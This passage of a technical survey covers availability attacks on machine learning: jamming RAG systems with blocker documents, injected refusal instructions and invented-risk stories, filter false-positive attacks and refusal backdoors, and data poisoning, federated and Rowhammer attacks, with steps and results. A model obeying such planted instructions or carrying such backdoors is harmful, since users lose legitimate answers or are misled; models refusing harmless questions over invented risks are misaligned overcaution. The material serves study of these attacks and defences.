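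A blocker has two parts. The first is a copy of the user's question, which puts the document's embedding close to the question's. This got more than 97% of blockers retrieved, and none was retrieved for any other question in the test. The second part has to make the model refuse, even though the other four retrieved documents may contain the answer. Shafran and colleagues tried three grounds for refusal: the model lacks information, an answer would be unsafe, or an answer would be false or misleading.

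Their main method writes the second part by trial and error:

1. Start with 50 meaningless tokens.
2. Pick one position at random and try 32 replacement tokens there.
3. Put each version in the document collection, ask the question, and record the system's answer.
4. Keep the version whose answer is closest in meaning to the desired refusal, and repeat.

The attacker must know the exact question, be able to edit the document repeatedly and see the answers, but needs no knowledge of the model or the embedding. Blocking one question took about 160 rounds of search on average, or roughly 5,000 queries. An operator could notice so many near-identical queries. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that many real attackers would be able to make far fewer.

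Across six small and medium-sized models, this method blocked 28% to 73% of the questions the system had answered before the attack. Llama-2-7B was among the easiest to jam, at 58% to 72%, and Mistral-7B was harder, at 28% to 45%. Blockers made for one model rarely worked on another. On eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these blockers stopped at most 13% of questions. Running the search directly against GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash blocked 30%, 10% and 30% of questions, but this test used only ten questions, so the gap between 10% and 30% is two questions.

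The optimised text is easy to detect because it is gibberish. The blockers' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged about 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents. A perplexity filter separated the two almost perfectly.

Rephrasing the user's question before retrieval also cut the attack's success rate, to between 2% and 16%. However, even without an attack, it caused the system to stop answering between 5% and 14% of questions, while a similar number became answerable. In one case the rephrasing turned a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and the model answered as if it were about Passover. Retrieving more documents gave less consistent protection. Going from three documents to ten reduced the success rate from 72% to 26% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B.

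### Planted instructions, including ones that disable a function

An attacker can also write a blocker that tells the model to ignore the other documents and refuse to answer. This is indirect prompt injection, and it takes much less computation because it needs no search. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, it blocked up to 90% of questions, often more than the optimised text did. The result depended heavily on the reason the model was told to give for refusing. With one document collection and embedding, Vicuna-7B followed 90% of instructions to refuse on safety grounds but only 23% of those to refuse because the answer would be misleading.

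An injected instruction can also disable part of a service while the rest keeps running, as Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. Vassilev and colleagues mention an instruction that bans the chatbot from searching the web. The user then loses access to current information, while the chatbot appears to work normally. Another instruction can leave the output empty. It could do this by making the model produce its end-of-sequence token before any text.

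These attacks all rely on the model obeying text that it should treat only as information. Developers can defend against them by training the model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in retrieved documents. Shafran and colleagues tested two training methods of this kind on 20 questions. The first, StruQ, reduced the success rate of injected refusals on Mistral-7B from 55–70% to 20–25%. But it raised the success rate of optimised gibberish from 25–35% to 50–65%. The second, SecAlign, also trains the model to avoid the undesired responses, and it reduced the success rate of both attacks to 20% or less on all three models tested. However, a model trained this way may ignore some legitimate instructions, according to SecAlign's developers.

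Newer models resist some injected instructions, but not all. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested several earlier attacks on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One attack, MutedRAG, plants an openly harmful instruction to make the model refuse to continue. On Natural Questions, a set of encyclopaedia questions, it blocked 75% of answers from Llama-3-8B but under 6% from GPT-5.2.

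Another attack, WDoS, puts its instruction inside a safety warning about the user's specific question. The warning says that the retrieved material is distorted and tells the model to refuse. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the attack blocked 88% of GPT-5.2's answers. But when Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that looks for injected instructions, screened new documents before they entered the collection, the attack's success on GPT-5.2 fell to zero.

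### Invented risks

Li and colleagues' own attack, TabooRAG, exploits safety training, in which developers teach a model to decline requests that could cause harm. The attacker plants a plausible but false document, containing neither instructions nor gibberish, that makes a harmless question appear risky. If the question asks for somebody's identity, for example, the document might describe a court order protecting that person. The model then declines to answer, which would be sensible if the document were true.

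The attacker never queries the target system. Instead, they build a substitute RAG system and use another language model to write the document:

1. The writing model produces competing documents, some that answer the question directly and some that are merely on the same topic.
2. It writes an account involving physical harm, social bias or a legal restriction, with specific events and recent dates. The opening paraphrases the question so that the system will retrieve the document.
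3. The attacker checks that fewer than three competing documents rank above it.
4. If it passes, the substitute system answers the question, and a judging model decides whether the answer is a refusal.
5. If either test fails, the writing model tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The attack stores successful strategies in a library and reuses them on similar questions. Without the library, its success rate against GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions fell from 76% to 46%, and the search needed about 19 attempts per question instead of 7.

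The table gives Li and colleagues' results on HotpotQA. The GPT-5.2 system retrieved almost every attack document there, so the differences in its results mostly reflect how the model responded to their text.

| Content of the planted document | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with Prompt-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish (Shafran and colleagues' method) | 44% | 25% | 7% |
| Openly harmful instruction (MutedRAG) | 68% | 5% | 3% |
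| Refusal instruction in a safety warning (WDoS) | 95% | 88% | 0% |
| Invented risk (TabooRAG) | 61% | 95% | 76% |

TabooRAG worked better on the newer model than on the older one. Li and colleagues think this kind of attack transfers well because developers train their models to refuse similar categories of request. Documents tested only against the small Llama-3-8B blocked 83% of GPT-5.2's answers on Natural Questions, so an attacker does not need access to an advanced model to test the documents.

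GPT-5.2 wrote the attack documents, judged the refusals and was also a target, which is a reason for doubt. It might be unusually susceptible to its own text. That can't explain the whole effect, because documents written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 66% of GPT-5.2's answers, and documents written by the smaller Qwen3-32B blocked 61%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a target, refused between 60% and 64% of questions across the three datasets. The researchers also had people check the judgements.

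Shafran and colleagues already suspected a link between safety training and jamming. Of three small models, Llama-2-7B had the best trustworthiness and toxicity scores on one benchmark and was also the easiest to jam. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the models' scores on other safety benchmarks did not follow the order of their vulnerability. TabooRAG is stronger evidence of the link, because its documents work by giving the model a safety reason to refuse.

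Changes to retrieval did not help much. Li and colleagues added keyword search and a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved documents by relevance. The attack's success on Natural Questions stayed at about 76% or rose as high as 90%, because the attack documents were written to be relevant and so ranked well. An automatic plausibility check passed 96% of the attack documents, but only 15% once the researchers removed invented details such as file names and dates. Documents evidently passed because of specific details, which an attacker can easily invent. Verifying where a document comes from would be a more direct defence, but that is difficult for a system built on open web content.

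### Answers that say nothing

An operator can count refusals, and a sudden increase on one topic would be a warning sign. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, designed an attack to avoid producing that sign. They call its effect a soft failure, in which the model gives a fluent, relevant answer that doesn't settle the question. For instance, when asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", the model discusses the song but says that sources conflict, when in fact the attacker invented the conflict.

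The attack, DEJA, also starts its document with the question and adds a passage to get it retrieved. A language model then writes several versions of the remaining text, keeps the best and recombines or revises them. To choose between versions, another language model gives each resulting answer a score *u* for how well it resolves the question, how specific it is and how much information it contains. The distance from the attacker's target score *τ* is

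*D*(*u*) = |*u* − *τ*|, multiplied by a penalty *λ* if *u* is above the permitted range

The search favours versions with a small *D*. The target lies between a useful answer and an outright refusal. The penalty applies only on the useful side of the target, because a useful answer defeats the attack.

In tests on Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, DEJA produced soft failures for 80% to 98% of questions, depending on the model and dataset, and outright refusals for at most about 14%. Perplexity filtering barely distinguished attack documents from genuine ones on Natural Questions, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It scored 0.20 on financial questions because the attack documents read more naturally than the genuine ones. Rephrasing the question reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 91%, and retrieving ten documents instead of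 four did not help.

These are old models, and the researchers ran only limited tests on proprietary ones. They also used the same scoring method to guide the attack and to measure its success, which could make the attack look better than it is, although they checked the scores against human judgements and other judging models. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B, documents written in a single attempt succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 81% for the full method, so a skilled attacker with a language model could probably get most of the effect without optimising the documents.

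Soft failures are also harder to classify than refusals. The user loses a useful answer, which is an availability problem, but also comes to believe in a dispute that does not exist, which is an integrity problem.

### Making a safety filter reject harmless requests

Many operators add a separate safety filter that checks requests before the main model answers them. One example is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. Most research has focused on jailbreaks, which exploit false negatives to get harmful requests past such protections. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) instead examines how an attacker could exploit false positives, where the filter rejects safe requests.

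They assume that the attacker can change the prompt template on a user's computer, the fixed text that the chatbot program adds to everything the user types. The attacker might do this through a software vulnerability or by persuading the user to download a malicious template. If *f* returns 1 for unsafe text and 0 for safe text, the attacker wants to replace the template *t* with a version *t*′ such that, for every harmless request *u*,

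*f*(*u* + *t*) = 0 but *f*(*u* + *t*′) = 1

An openly harmful sentence in the template would often work, but a user who looked at the file might notice it. The attacker therefore searches for something short and innocuous that minimises

average failure to trigger the filter + *w*₁ × length² + *w*₂ × similarity to the original harmful sentence

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the importance of concealment. The search begins with a harmful sentence that already triggers the filter. In the white-box version, the attacker uses the filter's gradients, which indicate how its output would respond to changes in the text, to find replacement tokens. The attacker also deletes tokens that the filter pays little attention to. After each round, only versions that still block enough requests remain.

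Adding text averaging 40 characters to the end of harmless requests made Llama Guard 3 block 98.8% of them. When the attacker could use only ordinary English words, about 30 characters were enough to get 97.4% blocked. Longer requests were harder to block, presumably because the added text made up a smaller share of the filter's input. Llama Guard 3 was also more vulnerable than the original Llama Guard. When the text was inserted at a random position, Llama Guard 3 blocked 84% of requests, while the original blocked 54%.

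Black-box attackers did less well against advanced models, blocking 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3 and 53% on GPT-3.5, but only 16% on GPT-4o. Text optimised on Llama Guard 3 and reused on GPT-4o blocked under 1% of requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that reasoning protects the newer model, but GPT-4o does not write out intermediate working before it answers, so there may be another explanation. TabooRAG's success on GPT-5.2 also suggests that newer models resist meaningless text but can still be made to refuse by a coherent false story.

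An attacker with access to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can make the model refuse harmless requests without searching for special text. Zhang, Xiong and Mao fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten harmless questions paired with refusals, and it then refused 57% of harmless requests. They also used 20 examples to plant a backdoor triggered by an ordinary polite sentence. The model refused 78% of requests containing that sentence. On GPT-4o, the same two methods produced refusal rates of only 2% and 13%. Backdoors are usually used in integrity attacks, but this backdoor attacks availability by making the model refuse requests.

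The two defences tested against the white-box attack, which alter the request at random or add protective text to it, lowered the attack's success but made the filter much less accurate. In the worst cases, it caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones with no attack under way. A simpler remedy is to check the template on the user's computer and delete the text the attacker added, which ends the attack. An attacker who can change files there could also crash the program, but the user would notice a crash at once, whereas repeated refusals may look like an overcautious chatbot.

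## Poisoning that makes a model inaccurate on most inputs

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to make a model worse on most inputs, unlike the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which left the filter better at catching spam. An attacker can try this by adding training data, sending harmful updates to a model that many participants train together, or altering the stored parameters. Neural networks have proved much harder to degrade with bad data than simple models, which a small amount can easily damage. An attacker who can change a neural network's parameters directly does far more harm.

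### The worst case for any learning algorithm

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved the limit given earlier. An attacker who controls a share *ε* / (1 + *ε*) of the examples can in general keep any algorithm from reaching an error of *ε*. For a target error of 5%, that share is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule and the algorithm's internal state.

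The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose training has to select one of two rules for a spam filter. Rule A classifies newsletters as spam and invoices as legitimate, rule B does the reverse, and they agree about all other mail. In the unpoisoned data, 5% of spam examples are newsletters if rule A is correct, or invoices if rule B is correct.

Suppose 2,100 training examples are labelled as spam, and 100 of them come from the attacker. If rule A is correct, the 2,000 honest examples include 100 newsletters, and the attacker adds 100 invoices. If rule B is correct, the honest examples include 100 invoices, and the attacker adds 100 newsletters. Either way, the filter receives 100 newsletters, 100 invoices and 1,900 other messages. The attacker does the same with the examples labelled as legitimate. The training data then can't show which rule is correct,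 and the wrong one misclassifies 5% of honest mail.

Collecting more data does not help, because the proportions stay the same. Below the threshold, learning is possible but may take a lot of data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, if the attacker's share falls short of the threshold by Δ, the number of examples needed is at least of the order of

*ε*/Δ² + *d*/Δ

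where *d* measures how complex the possible rules are. Halving the gap quadruples the first term.

Random labelling mistakes do much less harm than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy when labels are wrong at random, at any rate below one half. Random mistakes are spread over all the data, whereas an attacker can concentrate on a rare kind of input, where a few mislabelled examples outweigh the correct ones.

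A system that learns from only one class of example is even more fragile. Kearns and Li considered rules that require a particular combination of features, chosen from *n* possible ones. An algorithm that learns such a rule only from positive examples can tolerate a share of malicious examples of less than *ε*/(*n* − 1), where *ε* is the target error. With 50 features and a target error of 5%, the limit is about 0.1%.

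They also proved that, given enough data, an algorithm that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with that data will reach a target error rate of *ε* if the attacker controls less than *ε*/4 of the data, or 1.25% for a 5% target. Finding that rule may take an impractical amount of time. Both results concern the worst possible data, and the upper limit applies even to the best possible algorithm. A real algorithm may therefore suffer much more damage than the limit implies, while real data may give the attacker fewer opportunities.

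### Wrong labels and calculated poison

The simplest form of indiscriminate poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels. It requires some control over labels but no knowledge of the model. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Adding enough mislabelled images to make up 2.9% of the training data reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 1.5 percentage points, but a small neural network lost only 0.05 points. Even when half of the training data had flipped labels, the two neural networks they tested lost no more than about 0.1 points.

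An attacker can do more damage by calculating which examples to add. This is the bilevel problem described earlier, in which the attacker chooses the data that makes the retrained model perform worst on legitimate inputs. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) solved a version of it for one added example in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on either side. The boundary's position depends only on the training examples on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary, so one well-placed example can move it.

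The attacker in their experiments knows the learning algorithm and the training data, and has a separate validation set for measuring the damage. The attack works as follows:

1. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM with this example included.
3. Calculate the direction in which moving the example would most increase the loss on the validation set.
4. Move the example a small distance in that direction.
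5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising noticeably.

If *x* is the position of the example, *t* the step size and *u* the direction of steepest increase, scaled to length one, each move is

new *x* = *x* + *tu*

Step 3 is the difficult part because the added example affects the validation loss only through training, so the attacker has to work out how the trained boundary would shift if the example moved slightly. Biggio and colleagues calculated this shift using the mathematical conditions that any optimal SVM boundary must satisfy, which must still hold after the example moves. The calculation assumes that the same examples continue to determine the boundary, so the steps have to be small.

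"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tested its attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs shown, adding a single malicious image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Kearns and Li's limit guarantees that an attacker who poisons about 1% of the training data can force an error of at least about 1%, whatever the learning algorithm, so most of this damage reflects a weakness of the SVM. However, the training sets were very small, and the results varied a lot between runs. The attack also left visible signs, such as a 7 whose lower part had straightened to look more like a 1.

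Regression models, which predict a number instead of a category, are vulnerable for a related reason. Ordinary least-squares regression minimises the sum of the squared errors, so a single extreme example can have an almost unlimited effect. The average is the simplest least-squares estimate. If 99 values are 0 and an attacker adds one value of 1,000, the average rises from 0 to 10. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) extended the gradient method to regression and optimised each added example's features together with its target value.

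### Why neural networks are harder to poison

The same approach can be written for any model that trains by minimising a smooth loss. Let *T* be the training loss, *E* the loss on the validation set and *θ* the model's parameters. When the added example *x* affects *E* only through training, the gradient the attacker needs is

d*E*/d*x* = −(∂²*T*/∂*x*∂*θ*) (∂²*T*/∂*θ*²)⁻¹ (∂*E*/∂*θ*)

From right to left, the terms describe how the parameters affect validation error, how sharply the training loss rises when the parameters change, and how moving the example changes the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters.

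The middle term is difficult to use with neural networks because it is a table with one row and one column for each parameter. Inverting it directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. A network with 450,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, would need a table of about 200 billion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, but developers usually stop training before that point.

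Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided both problems by training the model for a limited number of steps, perhaps 60 to 200, then reversing them one at a time and adding up the poisoned example's influence on each. The method reconstructs the earlier parameters as it goes, so it does not have to store them all.

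Muñoz-González and colleagues tested their attack on a spam dataset with 100 training emails. With control of 15% of the training data, the attack raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. On MNIST, poisoning under 6% of the training data almost doubled the error of logistic regression. The attack was more effective when it targeted a single digit. With less than 4% of the data poisoned, the error on images of 8 rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the model misclassified them as 3s. The researchers call this a targeted availability attack, but under NIST's 2025 taxonomy it would probably count as targeted poisoning, and so as an integrity attack.

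The results were much weaker on a convolutional neural network, a type of model designed for images. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 clean ones had no significant effect on its error, but the same number raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%.

Lu and colleagues developed a stronger attack in 2022, called Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA). It trains a second neural network to generate thousands of poisoned images at once:

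1. The attacker first trains the generator to reproduce ordinary training images, so that its output will look normal.
2. The attacker estimates how changing the generator would affect the target model after retraining, and adjusts the generator to increase the target's error.
3. The target model takes 20 training steps on the clean and poisoned data together.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the researchers train a new model from scratch on the combined data and measure its accuracy.

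The images keep their original labels, which makes this a clean-label attack. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed with three poisoned images for every hundred clean ones. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and ResNet-18 is a deeper convolutional network.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy without attack | Loss from label flipping | Loss from back-gradient attack | Loss from TGDA |
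|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, small neural network | 98.0% | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.4% | 0.5 | Not tested | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 0.2 | Not tested | 5.5 |

TGDA more than doubled the error of ResNet-18, from 5.1% to 10.6%, but a model that is right nearly 90% of the time is still usable for many purposes. On MNIST, the poisoned convolutional network had an error of 2.0%, less than the 3% that a worst-case attacker could cause on worst-case data with the same amount of poison, according to Kearns and Li's limit.

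The attack was also slow. Poisoning ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, and the back-gradient attack would have been even slower, since it needed 2,153 hours for the convolutional network on MNIST. Lu and colleagues also found that two earlier attacks became less effective as the training set grew, even when the poisoning rate stayed the same. Experiments with 100 or 1,000 training examples may therefore exaggerate the danger to larger systems.

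In a later paper, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) investigated whether better optimisation would close the gap. They compared TGDA with an attack that changes the parameters directly. TGDA shifted the parameters of the MNIST convolutional network by 74% of their overall size but reduced its accuracy by only 1.1 points. A direct change of 50% reduced accuracy by 24.8 points, and a direct change of 100% reduced it by 86.2. Much less accurate models therefore exist close to the original, but training on the poisoned data did not produce them.

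Part of the explanation is a limit on how far poisoned data can push. Training settles where the pushes from all the examples cancel out. To make it settle at a chosen set of bad parameters, the poison has to balance the push from the clean data:

(1 − *λ*) × average clean push + *λ* × average poison push = 0

where *λ* is the poisoning rate. For logistic regression, the useful part of the push from any one poisoned example cannot exceed about 0.28, however extreme the example is. Suppose the clean data pushes away from the bad parameters with a strength of 0.05. The attacker then needs at least 0.05/0.28, or about 18 poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones, which is a poisoning rate of 15%. Below that rate, no algorithm can construct poison that makes training settle there. Least-squares regression has no such ceiling, so even a very small amount of poison can be enough.

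The threshold depends on the target parameters, and an attacker can always choose a less ambitious target. Still, the threshold explains why some attacks fail below a certain poisoning rate no matter how much computation the attacker uses.

### Removing poison from training data

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. Reject On Negative Impact, the defence for SpamBayes, does this by testing each email's effect on the filter. Other methods remove examples that lie far from the rest of their class, or that a preliminary model fits poorly. These methods work well against crude attacks, because an example that changes a simple model a lot often looks unusual.

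Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022) that an attacker who expects these filters can often get around them. They made passing the filter a condition of the attacker's optimisation problem and placed the poisoned examples close together. Clustered examples look like normal data rather than outliers, and they also shift the averages that some filters use to define what is normal. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The same filters had stopped earlier attacks that were not designed to evade them.

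Those results are for simple models, but sanitisation did not do much better against TGDA on neural networks. When Lu and colleagues removed the 3% of examples with the largest loss, the damage to the small MNIST network fell from 1.50 to 1.49 points. Sever, a defence that looks for examples whose gradients stand out from the rest, reduced it to 1.32 points. At least three quarters of the damage remained across the three MNIST models with Sever, although Lu and colleagues describe it as significantly reducing the attack's effectiveness.

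Trimmed loss combines filtering with training. It was developed for regression and works as follows, if the defender expects *n* of the examples to be clean:

1. Fit a model to *n* examples chosen at random.
2. Measure the model's error on every example, including those left out.
3. Keep the *n* examples with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat until the selection stops changing.

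In the earlier example of 99 zeros and one value of 1,000, trimming one example would normally remove the poison and restore the average to zero. But the defender has to estimate how many examples to discard, and trimming may keep poison that fits the model well. It can also discard legitimate but unusual examples, which makes the model less accurate on rare cases.

A partitioned ensemble offers a guarantee that does not depend on recognising the poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, train one model on each part, and let the models vote on every input. One added example can affect only one model. If the winning class has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up has *v*₂, then *r* poisoned examples cannot change the result as long as

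2*r* < *v*₁ − *v*₂

A corrupted model can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. Suppose there are 250 models, with 150 voting for the winner and 80 for the runner-up. The gap is 70, so no set of 34 added examples can change the prediction, however the attacker made them.

The guarantee covers far fewer poisoned images than the attacks in the experiments use. In a training set of 50,000 images, 34 is less than 0.1%, while 3% would be 1,500. Each of the 250 models also learns from only 200 images, so it tends to be less accurate. The defender can improve accuracy by using fewer, larger parts, but then fewer votes protect each prediction.

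### Malicious updates in federated learning

Participants in federated learning send updates instead of data, so a malicious participant can choose an update directly, without finding data that would produce it. If the server simply averages the updates, one participant can move the average as far as they like by sending a large enough update.

Robust averaging limits the influence of extreme updates. In a trimmed mean, for example, the server discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg attacked such methods in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). Their attacker estimates the average *m* and standard deviation *s* of the honest updates for each parameter, then has every malicious participant send

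*m* − *zs*

where *z* is small enough that some honest updates lie even further from the average. Honest updates vary considerably because participants hold different data, so the server may discard some of them and keep the malicious ones. Each round shifts the model only slightly, but the shifts all go in the same harmful direction and accumulate. With 20% of participants malicious, the attack reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%.

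In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr, Kairouz and Ramage argued that these earlier experiments had assumed far too many malicious participants. To match the 20% in Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg's experiment, an attacker would have to compromise 20 million phones in a service that trains on 100 million. They found that under more realistic conditions, federated learning was highly robust even with simple defences that need little computation.

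Such services also use only a small sample of devices in each round. If 0.1% of devices are compromised and the server picks 100 at random, about 90% of rounds include no malicious device. The server can limit the damage by capping the size of each update. If it averages 1,000 updates of at most size *C*, one attacker can move the result by no more than *C*/1,000 in a round.

These arguments apply best to services with very many users. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 10% of the participants and probably takes part in every round. A hospital may be harder to compromise than a phone, but that protection comes from the hospital's own security, and the size of the group adds little.

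### Memory faults that corrupt parameters

An attacker can also damage a trained model by changing its parameters in memory. Rowhammer can do this without permission to write to that memory. Computer memory stores bits as electrical charges in closely packed rows, and a program that rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows enough to flip some bits.

Flipping a single bit can change a model parameter enormously. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, some bits hold the exponent, which sets a number's scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a parameter of 0.5 into 32,768. The change carries through the rest of the network and can outweigh the contributions of the other parameters.

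*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory, and the bit flips reduced the accuracy of machine learning models by up to 80%. Indiscriminate data poisoning of neural networks has reduced accuracy far less, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that changing parameters directly does much more harm. But the attacker must run a program on the same processor as the victim's model, which is most plausible where a cloud provider lets several customers share one.

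NVIDIA mainly recommends turning on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair small errors. But *GPUThor* (2026) concludes that error correction is not a secure defence, because the extra bits can repair only a limited number of errors in the same block. Its attacks produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on graphics processors.

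Other research has used Rowhammer on graphics processors to gain control of the whole system, according to *GPUThor*. An attacker with that much access might prefer to copy the model or install a backdoor rather than make it inaccurate. If the attack only reduces accuracy, an operator can regularly compare the parameters with a trusted copy and reload them if they differ. This would not prevent the damage, but users would receive bad answers for less time.

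### A few hundred documents that make a language model write gibberish

Poisoning research usually measures the attacker's power as a share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that one kind of attack instead needs about the same number of poisoned samples however large the dataset is. Larger datasets therefore don't make large language models safer from this attack. They would if the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a great deal of text.

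The researchers planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 training tokens per parameter. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller models and repeated every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

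The effect was measured by comparing the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger, using 300 test prompts. An increase of more than 50 counted as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

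The researchers also tested a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German, using a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and again the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

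Clean data probably offers so little protection because it does not contain the trigger phrase, and so gives the model no evidence about what should follow it. In indiscriminate poisoning, by contrast, every clean example pushes the model back towards correct answers on the inputs the attacker wants to spoil. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison.

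The need for a trigger also limits the attack as a way of denying service, because the model works normally for anyone whose input does not contain it. The attacker has to get the trigger into other people's prompts, perhaps by putting it in web pages or documents that a chatbot will retrieve. That would be an availability attack on those conversations, but it would not make the model inaccurate on most inputs.

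Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

The backdoor is less certain to survive until the model reaches users. Developers follow this first stage with further training, including safety training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor persists through that. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced this type of backdoor, found in 2024 that it did persist in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but their attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, hundreds of times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Current commercial models are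 also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned examples.

Developers may be able to filter out this poison, because long runs of random tokens have very high perplexity. The German backdoor would be harder to filter out this way, because its documents can consist of normal sentences in two languages. A defender can also search the trained model for triggers, since ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal a backdoor.

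## Data altered so that models cannot learn from it

People who publish photographs may not want companies to train models on them. One proposed protection is to alter every picture slightly before publishing it, so that a model trained on the altered pictures performs badly on ordinary ones. Researchers call the altered pictures unlearnable data. The publisher leaves the labels unchanged and keeps the alterations too small for people to notice. In most experiments, each colour value of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8.

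The publisher faces the same mathematical problem as an indiscriminate poisoner. But a poisoner usually controls a few per cent of the training set, while the publisher alters all of it and causes a far larger loss of accuracy.

Researchers call this an availability attack for two reasons. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, use the term because the attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, use it because the data are no longer available for machine learning. Neither reason depends on the motive, which is usually to protect the data's owner but may also be to give the owner a commercial advantage. Fowl and colleagues suggest that a social media company could alter its users' pictures before displaying them, so that rivals who copy them gain nothing while the company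 trains on the originals.

### Noise that minimises the training error

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its errors, so an image on which the model makes almost no error has little effect on them. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, used this to design noise that makes every image easy to classify for the wrong reason. If *x* is an image, *y* its label, *δ* the noise, *θ* the parameters of a model *f* and *L* the loss, their problem is

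minimise over *θ* the average of [ minimum over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], with no value in *δ* larger than *ε*

Ordinary poisoning sets a maximisation against a minimisation, but here both steps reduce the same loss. The method works as follows:

1. Start with an untrained network, called the source model, and the unaltered images.
2. Train the source model for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
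3. For each image, calculate how changing each pixel would affect the loss, and move every pixel a small distance in the direction that lowers it.
4. Cut back any change larger than *ε*, and repeat step 3 several times.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the source model's error rate on the altered images falls below a chosen threshold.

The source model trains only briefly in each round. If it trained longer, it would presumably learn the real content of the pictures, and the noise would have little error left to remove.

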